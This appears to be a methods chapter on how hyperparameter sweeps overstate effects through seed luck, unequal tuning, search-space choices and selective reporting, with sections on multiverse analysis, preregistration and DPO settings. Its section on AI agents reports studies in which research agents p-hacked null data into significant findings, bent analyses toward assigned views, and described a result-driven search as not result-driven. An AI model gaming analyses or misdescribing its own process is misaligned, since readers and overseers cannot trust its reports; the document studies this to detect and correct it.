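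Suppose the tax team trains one model at each of six settings, and all six have a true task accuracy of 70 per cent. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the six runs will score about 75 per cent on average and the worst about 65. The team will see a gap of about 10 points between settings that are equally accurate. Its best result will be about 5 points too high, which is the smallest difference the team cares about.

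These figures come from the distribution of the largest of several random draws. Let z be a run's distance above the true accuracy, in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the probability that one run falls below z. All k runs fall below z with probability Φ(z)^k. For six runs this reaches one half at z = 1.23, so the best run has an even chance of being at least 4.9 points too high. To get the average instead of the median, differentiate Φ(z)^k, which gives the density of the best result, then multiply by z and integrate:

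c_k = ∫ z·k·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the bell curve. With n seeds per setting, the best mean exceeds the true mean by c_k·σ/√n on average. The worst mean falls below it by the same amount on average, so the expected gap between the best and worst is 2c_k·σ/√n.

| Settings tried | c_k | Excess with one seed each (points) | Excess with three seeds each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
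| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

With three seeds at each of the six settings, the best mean is still about 3 points too high, and the gap is still about 6 points.

Real settings usually differ, so the winner tends to be partly good and partly lucky. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of σ_s across settings, the share of the winner's lead over the average setting that is real is, on average,

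σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ²/n)

When σ_s and σ are both 4 points, half the lead is real with one seed per setting and three quarters with three seeds.

The team can correct for this by rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only the new runs. Luck in the old runs helped that setting get chosen, and it won't carry over to the new ones. The team should also rerun λ = 0, since an unlucky baseline inflates the difference just as much. It should fix the number of new runs in advance, because rerunning until the result looks good is another way of picking the best result.

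Fresh seeds don't remove luck in the test prompts. If λ = 0.1 happens to suit the 500 prompts the team used to choose it, new models trained at λ = 0.1 will probably do well on those prompts too. The team can avoid this by writing 1,000 prompts, choosing the setting on one half and reporting results on the other.

This takes fewer runs than repeating the whole sweep. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 11 seeds per setting, according to the earlier power calculation. Confirming one value of λ against zero therefore takes 22 new runs, while running 11 seeds at all six values would take 66. If the first stage is noisy, it may lead to a mediocre setting, but the second stage will still give a fair estimate of that setting's effect.

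### Lucky seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) measured how much the random seed alone can change a result. He trained the same image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.23, but individual runs ranged from 89.01 to 90.83. That gap of 1.82 points is about what a normal distribution predicts for 10,000 draws. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers at the time widely treated a difference of that size as a significant improvement.

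A much smaller search also produces outliers. Picard fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with 50 seeds each. The best and worst runs of each model differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points, a gap that was also large enough to support a publication. He thinks these runs understate the variation because each model's runs all started from the same pretrained weights.

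Researchers can search for lucky seeds without meaning to. Each time they adjust the code or a hyperparameter and train again, the random part of the result also changes. If the tax team tries λ = 0.1, then 0.12, then 0.09, and keeps the best, the differences between those weights are probably negligible, so the team has in effect tried three seeds. Picard suspects that such trial and error, together with reviewers' preference for high scores, has led to many overstated results.

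His classifiers fell well short of the best accuracy even in 2021. He expected better models to vary less between runs, but still to vary. Longer training didn't reduce the spread much, since 500 runs of twice the length still spanned 1.3 points. He recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. Readers also need the number of runs, because the gap between the minimum and maximum grows with more runs.

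### What else a team can select

Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, list 41 design decisions that can lead to false conclusions. Several involve selection. In p-hacking, researchers choose the data or the analysis while analysing the results, and keep whatever gives a significant result. In HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), they present an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it.

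In a sweep of a loss weight, selection can enter in at least six places:

| What the team selects | How this creates an effect | Possible signs in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The team keeps the best run or repeats only disappointing ones | "Best run" scores, or more seeds for one method than another |
| Checkpoints | The team reports each run's peak on the test prompts | Methods compared at different training steps with no stated rule |
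| Outcomes | The team measures several and reports those that improved | An outcome in the methods section with no result |
| Judge thresholds | The team tries several cut-offs for "harmful" | An unusual cut-off and no results at neighbouring ones |
| Ranges | The team trims the values of λ where the method fails | A plateau that ends exactly where the plot does |
| Failed runs | The team drops runs that diverged | Fewer points than settings times seeds, or averages over "successful" runs |

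A reader can use these signs to decide which results to ask for, but they don't prove that the team selected its results. A plot may end at λ = 1, for example, because the team ran out of computing time.

Judge thresholds are easy to overlook because changing them requires no new training. Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for safety. If answers below 30 count as harmful, the penalty might lower the rate of harmful answers from 12 to 11 per cent. With a threshold of 50, the rate for the same answers might fall from 24 to 17 per cent. A team that has saved the scores can plot the result at every threshold in minutes, which removes the suspicion that it chose the threshold to make the effect look larger.

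Dropping failed runs can be reasonable if the team reports how many it dropped and why. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) started with 224 runs in a study of how batch size affects image classifiers. They excluded nine that failed to converge and another 115 that never reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training data. They gave these counts and marked the excluded runs on their plots, so readers can see that the main conclusion describes fewer than half of the runs. Someone choosing a batch size would also want to know which settings made training fail.

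### Unequal tuning

Gundersen and colleagues also warn about researchers who tune their favoured algorithm carefully and the baseline hardly at all. The favoured method then gets more chances to be lucky and is more likely to reach settings that really suit it. Rerunning both methods with fresh seeds corrects the first advantage but not the second, because the baseline is still badly tuned.

An ablation of a loss weight creates this inequality. The tax team tries four learning rates at each of six values of λ, one of which is zero, so it tests 20 settings with the penalty and only four without it. Even if all 24 settings have the same true accuracy, the best measured accuracy will be about 7.5 points too high with the penalty and about 4.1 points too high without it, so the penalty will seem to add 3.4 points.

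The team could try 16 more settings of the unpenalised method, with finer learning-rate steps and shorter training runs, then compare the best setting from each method using fresh seeds. Shorter runs are especially worth trying because early stopping is the obvious alternative to a KL penalty. Penalised runs also take longer, so the team should report computing time as well as the number of settings.

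A study of multi-task learning shows what can happen when researchers give a simple baseline proper attention. When a network learns several tasks at once, the simplest objective is the sum of the task losses, each with a weight of 1. Many papers had argued that this works badly and proposed specialised optimisers. One of them, PCGrad, looks for pairs of tasks whose gradients g_i and g_j point in conflicting directions, meaning that g_i·g_j is negative. It then removes the conflicting part:

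g_i ← g_i − (g_i·g_j / ‖g_j‖²)·g_j

Most specialised multi-task optimisers compute a separate gradient for every task, so they need more computation as the number of tasks grows. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested PCGrad and several others against minimising the plain sum of the task losses. They gave every method the same standard regularisation, such as early stopping, dropout or a penalty on large parameters. On Multi-MNIST, a simple two-task benchmark, they ran each method ten times, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Across their supervised and reinforcement-learning benchmarks, no specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum.

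Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialised optimisers work partly as regularisers, so a baseline with ordinary regularisation matches them. They also point out that several earlier papers reported results on the validation data, which makes overfitting easier. They didn't test the newest optimisers of the time, and their benchmarks aren't alignment tasks.

Their result doesn't mean that loss weights are unimportant. They describe a concurrent review by Xin and colleagues, which found that a sum with tuned weights could also match the specialised methods. In both studies the simple objective did well once researchers had tuned something. If researchers compare a new method with an untuned sum, they can't tell whether the method or the tuning made the difference.

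### When the search space decides the winner

Two teams can search equally hard and still reach opposite conclusions because they searched different ranges. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this hyperparameter deception. They first repeated a well-known experiment by Wilson and colleagues that compared optimisers by training the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They searched learning rates in powers of two and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. SGD beat Adam, as in the original study.

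Cooper and colleagues then widened the search for Adam to include its constant ε. With the best settings from this search, all the optimisers performed about equally well. This reversal makes sense because Adam's step is η·m/(√v + ε). If ε is much larger than √v, the step is close to (η/ε)·m, which is SGD with momentum. A wide enough search over ε therefore includes something very like SGD, so a well-tuned Adam should be able to match SGD.

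A search over a loss weight λ that includes zero contains the unpenalised method, so the best λ can't be truly worse than no penalty. We therefore learn little about the penalty from a report that "tuning λ never hurt".

Significance tests don't solve this problem because they measure variation between runs at the settings the researchers chose. Each of the two Adam searches could produce a statistically convincing answer. Cooper and colleagues argue that statistics is the wrong tool because researchers don't draw their search spaces at random from any known distribution. Cooper and colleagues instead use modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity.

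"Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It" imagines a demon that can run any allowed search within a time budget t and delete any records it dislikes before handing over the rest. A way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if the demon could use it to convince us that one algorithm is better and, by searching differently, to convince us of the opposite. The demon represents the worst case of the choices that honest researchers make by habit or convenience. The paper proposes a modified random search as a defence and proves that it can't lead to contradictory conclusions within the time budget.

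The guarantee covers consistency, not which algorithm is truly better. It also depends on which searches the demon may use, so someone still has to decide which ranges are reasonable. The tax team could apply the idea informally by repeating its comparison over a second plausible set of learning rates and claiming a benefit only if both searches show one. This wouldn't provide the formal guarantee, but it would catch a reversal like the one between Adam and SGD.

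### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under many reasonable combinations of choices and reports how the conclusion varies. Psychologists developed the method, and Bell and colleagues adapted it to machine learning. They reran the comparison of SGD and Adam over learning rates from 0.0001 to 1 and values of ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴.

Testing every combination was impossible, so the researchers evaluated 96 points and fitted a statistical model that predicts the results in between and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. After each batch, they chose the new points that would most reduce the total uncertainty over the space. An ordinary tuning algorithm would have sampled mostly from the best region and revealed little about the rest.

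SGD with momentum outperformed Adam over a large middle range of learning rates, starting at about 0.001. Adam did better below that range and apparently also at the very highest learning rates, where the estimate was less certain. The learning rate explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the difference between the two optimisers, while ε explained almost none.

This seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues, who changed which optimiser won by tuning ε. The results differ partly because Cooper and colleagues compared each optimiser's best result, whereas Bell and colleagues studied the whole space. One good value of ε can raise Adam's best score while making little difference elsewhere. The multiverse may also not have included values of ε large enough for Adam to behave like SGD. Bell and colleagues accept that a more extensive search might find a modest benefit from tuning ε.

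Bell and colleagues' map is also a limited guide to which optimiser is better, because they gave both optimisers the same learning rate at each point, and the same rate produces very different steps in SGD and Adam. The wide region where SGD does better may therefore mean only that those learning rates suit SGD. They conclude that the choice of optimiser may matter little once each has a suitable learning rate.

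If the tax team has saved every answer, it can run a small multiverse analysis without extra training. It can calculate the harmful-answer rate with three thresholds, two judges and the last three checkpoints, which gives 18 versions of each comparison. If the penalty helps by 5 points or more in 17 of them, the choice of analysis hardly matters. If it helps in only six, the team should report which six. All 18 versions use the same training runs, so a lucky seed would affect them all, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

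### Selection by AI agents

AI agents can now run sweeps and write up the results, which makes it easy to try many analyses and report only one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research with little human involvement. Both systems score their experiments and choose which to develop or report. If that choice depends on test results, it favors runs that did well by chance.

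To check this, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects. In the original version, the experiments ranked in the same order on the test data as on the training and validation data. In the altered version, they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. They ran the system's selection step on each version ten times per project, or 200 times in all. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same experiments from both versions.

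| Experiment chosen (% of 200 trials) | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

In both systems, the shift is too large to be chance. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest experiment in the original version, but chose it almost half the time when that experiment had the best test score. Real experiments seldom show such an extreme conflict between validation and test scores, so the bias is probably smaller in practice. Both systems are also from 2025. Developers can prevent this bias by keeping test results out of the selection step.

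An agent can also select an analysis that fits an opinion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. A short prompt assigned pro-immigration views to some agents and anti-immigration views to others. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each view and repeated the experiment on three other disputed questions.

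The two groups reached conclusions that matched their assigned views. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72 per cent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship.

The complete record of each agent's work shows that the two groups had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap appeared as each group tried different measures and controls, and it widened when the agents chose their final models. Most of the reports contained no obvious mistake. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, and at least two of three human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Reviewers who see only the final analysis can't tell which other analyses the agent tried and rejected.

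*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two times. The researchers asked coding agents, which had no opinion to defend, for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 trials where its code ran properly. Across four agents, the share of trials with a significant result ranged from 54 to 98 per cent, whereas a valid test would give about 5 per cent.

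Testing 18 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level gives at least one significant result 60 per cent of the time, so an agent could reach about that rate by testing each outcome once and reporting the best. To reach 98 per cent, it would also have to vary other choices, such as which participants to include or which variables to control for.

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the immigration experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the assigned views no longer affected the conclusions. But GPT-6-Luna is the same model that found significant effects in 97 of 99 worthless trials, so developers can't assume that an agent that resists one kind of bias will resist another.

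### Complete logs and selective replay

One response to these findings is to require complete records. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw in AI-generated research, using 200 cases for each flaw, half of them sound. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74 per cent of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting, its accuracy rose from 53.5 to 70 per cent, but it still missed a third of the flawed cases and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the sound ones.

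Miao and colleagues use the logs to measure how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. An m-value of 0.03 means the result lies in the outer 3 per cent of the analyses that agents with different views produced from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which agents are included. Adding agents with more extreme views would make an extreme result look ordinary, even with the same data and the same reported analysis.

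Gunsilius and colleagues propose selective replay, which takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They save the code for the reported analysis and run it on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one and those where it is larger. Then they run the agent from scratch on some of each and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which it does so, a₀ is the share of the others, and p is the reported p-value, the corrected value is

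p_corrected = p·a₁ / [ p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀ ]

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In one example, GPT-6-Luna reported a negative link between immigration and support for helping the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (a₁ = 0.158) and 32 of 500 others (a₀ = 0.064), so the corrected p-value is about 0.03. In its log, the agent called its search a "breadth check" that wasn't driven by results, but it was about two and a half times as likely to choose this analysis when the p-value was favourable.

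The correction removes most false findings but also misses some real ones. These are the percentages of simulated trials with a significant result, using 240 replays for each trial:

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | GPT-6-Luna's own test | After selective replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (by design) | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| 6.2 points | 78.8 | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| 9.6 points | 99.0 | 100.0 | 87.9 |

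With 640 replays, the rate of false findings was 5.1 per cent. A test chosen in advance has more power and needs no replays, so selective replay makes most sense when the researcher wanted the agent to explore.

The method also assumes that no one revised the prompt after seeing results, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that it chooses the same analysis reasonably often. In the trials with no effect, 19 of 99 analyses never came up in any replay, and Gunsilius and colleagues counted those as not significant.

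Selective replay would be hard to apply to a sweep of a loss weight, because the independent units are training runs and a sweep with 18 runs has too few to subsample. A team whose agent chose the best λ would do better to use the computing time for training runs with new seeds.

### What preregistration can and cannot do

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for extending the practice from psychology to experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, where another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. To illustrate, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number mentioned before a question shifts language models' answers, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The estimated effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher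 could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Much of her template applies to training sweeps, though it wasn't designed for them. Researchers fill in the exact model versions, the judge's prompt, the rules for excluding results, the primary outcome and the smallest effect that would count. They also report how many variants they tried during piloting. A team that registers λ = 0.1 after trying 15 values has a weaker claim than one that chose 0.1 in advance, even if the registered experiments are identical.

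Before an exploratory sweep, a team can register the grid, the outcomes, the rule for choosing a winner and the number of fresh seeds for the final comparison, even though it doesn't yet know which weight will win. The sweep then generates a hypothesis, such as "λ = 0.1 lowers the harmful-answer rate by at least 5 points", and runs with the fresh seeds test it. The team can also explore anything else it notices, provided it labels those findings as exploratory.

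Preregistration doesn't fix a bad design. A registered sweep with one learning rate has the same confound as an unregistered one, and a registered baseline can still be badly tuned. Preregistration also depends on honesty about timing, because a team could run the sweep privately and register the plan afterwards. Complete, dated logs make that harder. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in the social sciences report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, although researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways.

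### What to report

A paper that includes these items lets a reader judge how much selection could have affected the result. The entries on the right are invented:

| Item | What the tax team might write |
|---|---|
| Planned grid | Six values of λ from 0 to 1, each at four learning rates, and 16 extra settings at λ = 0 |
| All runs | 7 pilot runs, 40 runs in the sweep and 22 confirmation runs; two diverged, both at λ = 1 |
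| Budget per method | 20 settings with the penalty and 20 without, with one seed each, and the GPU-hours for both |
| Selection rule | Lowest harmful-answer rate among settings within 5 points of the best unpenalised accuracy, using the first 500 prompts |
| Confirmation | 11 fresh seeds at the chosen λ and 11 at the best unpenalised setting, using the other 500 prompts |
| Decided after seeing results | The breakdown of harmful answers by topic |

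The team should also publish a file with one row per run, including failed runs, that lists the settings, seed, date and every outcome. This takes no extra computing time and lets readers try other thresholds or selection rules. If the team had skipped the confirmation runs, readers could also work out from the 20 settings per method and the 4-point standard deviation that luck alone might have improved each method's best score by about 7.5 points.

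## Which conclusions a sweep supports, and how far they carry

A team can tune every method fairly, run enough seeds and publish every result, and still claim more than its runs support. Suppose the tax team has confirmed with fresh seeds that λ = 0.1 lowers the harmful-answer rate by 8 points. That doesn't establish that 0.03 would do as well, that 0.1 suits a larger model, or that the penalty works by keeping the model close to the original. Each claim needs its own evidence:

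| Claim | Least evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The term helps here | Fresh seeds at zero and at the chosen weight, with the learning rate tuned for both | Whether it helps with another model or dataset |
| The exact value is unimportant within this range | Several values from one end of the range to the other, with every pair passing an equivalence test | Values outside the range, and outcomes the team didn't measure |
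| The value must be retuned | The same sweep on two models or datasets, then fresh seeds on which the copied value does clearly worse than the target's own best value | Which feature of the model or dataset moves the best value |
| The term improves the trade-off | Sweeps of the term and of simple rivals such as early stopping, with a better result on one outcome at the same level of the other | Outcomes outside the trade-off |
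| The term works for the stated reason | Runs that change the supposed cause but not the weight, and runs that change the weight but not the supposed cause | Other causes that change along with the supposed one |

Researchers can easily make the last claim by accident. They usually add a term for a reason, so when the results improve, the reason seems confirmed as well.

### Why a sweep doesn't reveal the mechanism

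In a well-run sweep, only λ and the retuned learning rate change, so the team can attribute the difference in results to λ, at least under the hyperparameters it held fixed. The team doesn't know how λ produced the difference, because raising λ changes many things at once, including how far the model moves from the reference, how much tax it learns and how long its answers are.

Answer length is a common suspect, because language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. In an invented case, a developer adds a term meant to make a chatbot more honest. A judge prefers the new model's answers to a fixed rival's 58 per cent of the time, up from 50, but the answers have also grown from 200 words to 300. To find out how much of the gain comes from length, the developer trains two more models. One has no honesty term but gets a small bonus for length, tuned until its answers average 300 words.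 The other has the honesty term and a small penalty on length, tuned until its answers average 200. These are the win rates:

| | 200 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Without the honesty term | 50 | 56 |
| With the honesty term | 52 | 58 |

The total effect splits into two parts:

58 − 50 = (58 − 52) + (52 − 50) = 6 + 2

Length accounts for 6 of the 8 points, which leaves 2 for everything else the term does, including any gain in honesty. The points can be divided this way because extra length adds 6 points in both rows. If the effect of length depended on the term, there would be no single split. The developer should also read some answers, since a length bonus may produce padding where the honesty term produced explanations.

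Comparing only the answers that happen to be about 200 words long, instead of doing the extra training, can mislead, because the two models may write answers of that length to different questions. If the wordier model is brief only when a question is easy, the comparison will make it look better than it is.

The tax team can test its explanation of the KL penalty in a similar way. If the penalty works only by keeping the model close to the reference, the comparison at equal KL should show no difference. Keeping λ at zero and limiting the KL by other means, such as a lower learning rate, should also make harmful answers rarer. Even if both predictions hold, distance from the reference may not be the cause, because a model that stays close has usually learned less tax too. To distinguish the two explanations, the team would need pairs of runs with equal task accuracy and different KL.

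### How the best DPO settings moved between models and datasets

To learn whether a weight carries over to another model or dataset, researchers have to repeat the sweep there. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) repeated a sweep on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every size with the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added between one and nine more settings at each size, mostly to cover more learning rates. Each model made one pass through about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci dataset. They tested the models on four chat benchmarks, scored by a language-model judge, and on seven conventional benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and common sense.

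On one chat benchmark, the best and worst settings for the 4-billion-parameter model were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would be expected to win 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the worst. The best setting gained only 176 points over the model before DPO, so the worst setting left the model worse than it started.

The table gives the best learning rate in units of 10⁻⁶, with the best β in brackets:

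| Parameters (billions) | All 11 benchmarks | Chat | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 (0.01) | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) |
| 1.7 | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) | 8 (0.01) |
| 4 | 2 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 2 (0.01) |
| 8 | 1 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.01) |
| 14 | 0.4 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |

The best learning rate on the average of all benchmarks doubled from the smallest model to the next, then fell twentyfold. It showed no such decline on the conventional benchmarks alone. The best β on the average of all benchmarks was 0.01 at every model size, but that was the lowest value tested, so a lower one might have done better. The runs used AdamW, which largely removes β's effect on the size of the updates, so these values are a poor guide for plain SGD.

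Mahadik and colleagues measured the cost of copying a setting as

regret = (best score − score of the copied setting) / (best score − worst score)

where all the scores come from the target model. Regret is 0 if the copied setting is the best of the nine and 1 if it is the worst. The setting that did best at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion but only 0.287 at 8 billion. Each setting had only one seed, so noise may explain part of this odd pattern, but the results give no support to the idea that settings transfer safely between models of similar size. Settings didn't transfer reliably to another family either. Qwen and Llama models of roughly 1 billion parameters ranked the nine settings similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlations for the two larger pairs were −0.67 and −0.40.

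They then repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, keeping the starting models and the tests the same. These are the regrets on the overall average:

| Parameters (billions) | Best Dolci setting, used on UltraFeedback | Best UltraFeedback setting, used on Dolci |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the nine settings, the two largest models did best on Dolci with the lowest learning rate and β, and worst with the highest of each. On UltraFeedback, the best and worst settings were swapped. If the rankings on the two datasets were unrelated, a swap like this would happen about one time in 72 at a given model size, so noise is unlikely to explain it at both sizes.

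The best learning rate may have risen because training was shorter, rather than because the content of the preference pairs changed. One pass took about 2,031 steps through Dolci and about 469 through UltraFeedback, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to learn as much. Training on a random 60,000 of the Dolci pairs would help separate the two explanations. If the best learning rate rose there too, the length of training would be the likelier cause. A developer with a new dataset should retune in either case.

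### Small models standing in for large ones

Researchers often tune on a small model to save computing time. The best settings may differ from those for a larger model, and a small model's answers may be too similar for a judge to rank reliably. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models score the same chat answers. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the judges' rankings of the nine settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, so the apparent best setting depended on the judge. A small model may also be incapable of the harm being studied. If it can't write working malware at any λ, a flat sweep doesn't show whether λ matters for a model that can.

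A short run on the target model was often a better guide than a full run on a smaller one. After 600 steps, about 30 per cent of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 or higher for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the setting that led after 600 steps also finished best, while the one copied from the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished almost last.

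Short runs are less reliable for sweeping the weight on a KL penalty. The penalty has almost no effect until the model has moved away from the reference, and the damage from over-training on a flawed reward tends to appear late. Early results may therefore favour too small a weight, so a team should run at least a few of the larger weights to the end of training.

### Measuring what retuning gains

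Regret gives the cost of copying one setting to one target. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single figure for a whole set of targets. They worked on simulated robots, not language models, and call each task an environment. They rescale the scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. An algorithm's sensitivity is then

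Φ = average of the best scores in each environment − best average score of any single setting

Here is an invented example with two environments:

| Weight | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Tuning the weight separately in each environment gives 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B, an average of 0.85. The best single weight, 0.1, averages 0.70 across the two. Φ is the difference, 0.15, which is the average gain from retuning for each environment. An alignment team could calculate Φ across models or datasets instead of environments.

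A weight can matter even when Φ is low. If a method worked in both environments at a weight of 0.1 and failed in both at every other value, Φ would be zero. Φ also depends on the choice of environments. Adding a third environment in which every weight scores 1 would lower Φ from 0.15 to 0.10.

Φ comes out too high with few seeds. Suppose six weights are equally good in both environments and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the six measured scores exceeds the true score by 1.27σ on average in each environment, while the highest two-environment average exceeds it by 0.90σ (1.27σ/√2). Φ then averages 0.37σ, even though retuning gains nothing.

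Adkins and colleagues avoided most of this error by running each setting 200 times. They tested seven versions of PPO on five tasks, with 625 settings that varied four hyperparameters, including one loss weight, the coefficient of a term that encourages exploration. Three versions rescale part of the training signal, partly so that one value of this weight will suit many tasks. All three raised both the tuned score and Φ. In two of them, Φ rose by more than the tuned score did, so the best single setting for all the tasks did worse with rescaling than without it. The researchers excluded settings that diverged in more than a tenth of runs, so Φ leaves out the risk of picking a value that makes training fail.

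In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues studied which hyperparameters matter, again outside language models. They trained ten algorithms on recorded behaviour to control robots, solve mazes or play Atari games. They used 114 datasets and usually tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. To measure a hyperparameter's importance, they took the strength of the rank correlation between its value and the score, then divided it by the total for all the hyperparameters.

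One to three hyperparameters usually dominated, but they often differed between datasets. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On the other tasks, the weight of a penalty on the policy mattered most for the algorithm ReBRAC. For another algorithm, VQ-BeT, one loss weight seldom mattered but ranked first on a dataset of human demonstrations with a hammer. A team that had found this weight unimportant on other datasets would probably have left it fixed on that one. Rank correlation, like a straight-line fit, can miss a weight whose best value lies in the middle of the range.

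Which algorithm seemed best also depended on the amount of tuning and the choice of datasets. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to stabilize. On Atari, the ranking stabilized within about 25 settings while scores kept rising. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 from the 57 robot and maze datasets, the winner differed from the overall winner in 21 to 25 per cent of draws. Claiming that a method is generally better therefore requires testing it on more than a handful of datasets.

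Copied settings worked better when they came from many datasets. For six algorithms, Omi and colleagues pooled the top tenth of settings across datasets and took the median of each hyperparameter. On 25 environments left out of the calculation, these medians scored 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a software library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. They achieved half of the gain from tuning without any runs on the new task, so they make a good centre for a new sweep.

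### When the same weight helps one student and not another

The auxiliary confidence loss, which lets a strong student trust its own answers over its weak supervisor's, is an alignment example of a term whose benefit depends on the models. In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that a student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

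With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median share across 22 language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain imitation. A team that tested only small students would have had good evidence for dropping the term, but that conclusion would have been wrong for large ones. The largest students also had a larger maximum weight α (0.75 instead of 0.5), so part of the difference could come from the weight. Testing both weights at both sizes would show how much.

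Burns and colleagues found that the method's threshold, which makes half of each batch count as "yes", had little or no effect for most pairs of models and most datasets but significantly improved results in a few. The threshold tells the student that half of the test's correct answers are "yes", so some of the gain in those few cases may come from this information rather than from the student's confidence in its own knowledge.

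They did find support for the intended mechanism. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. But part of the loss's benefit may come from preventing late over-training, which early stopping also prevents. When the gap between the models was large, using correct labels to stop training at the best moment raised the recovered share by about 15 points with plain imitation but only 5 with the confidence loss. This kind of early stopping isn't a practical substitute for the loss, because it needs correct labels that the supervisor lacks.

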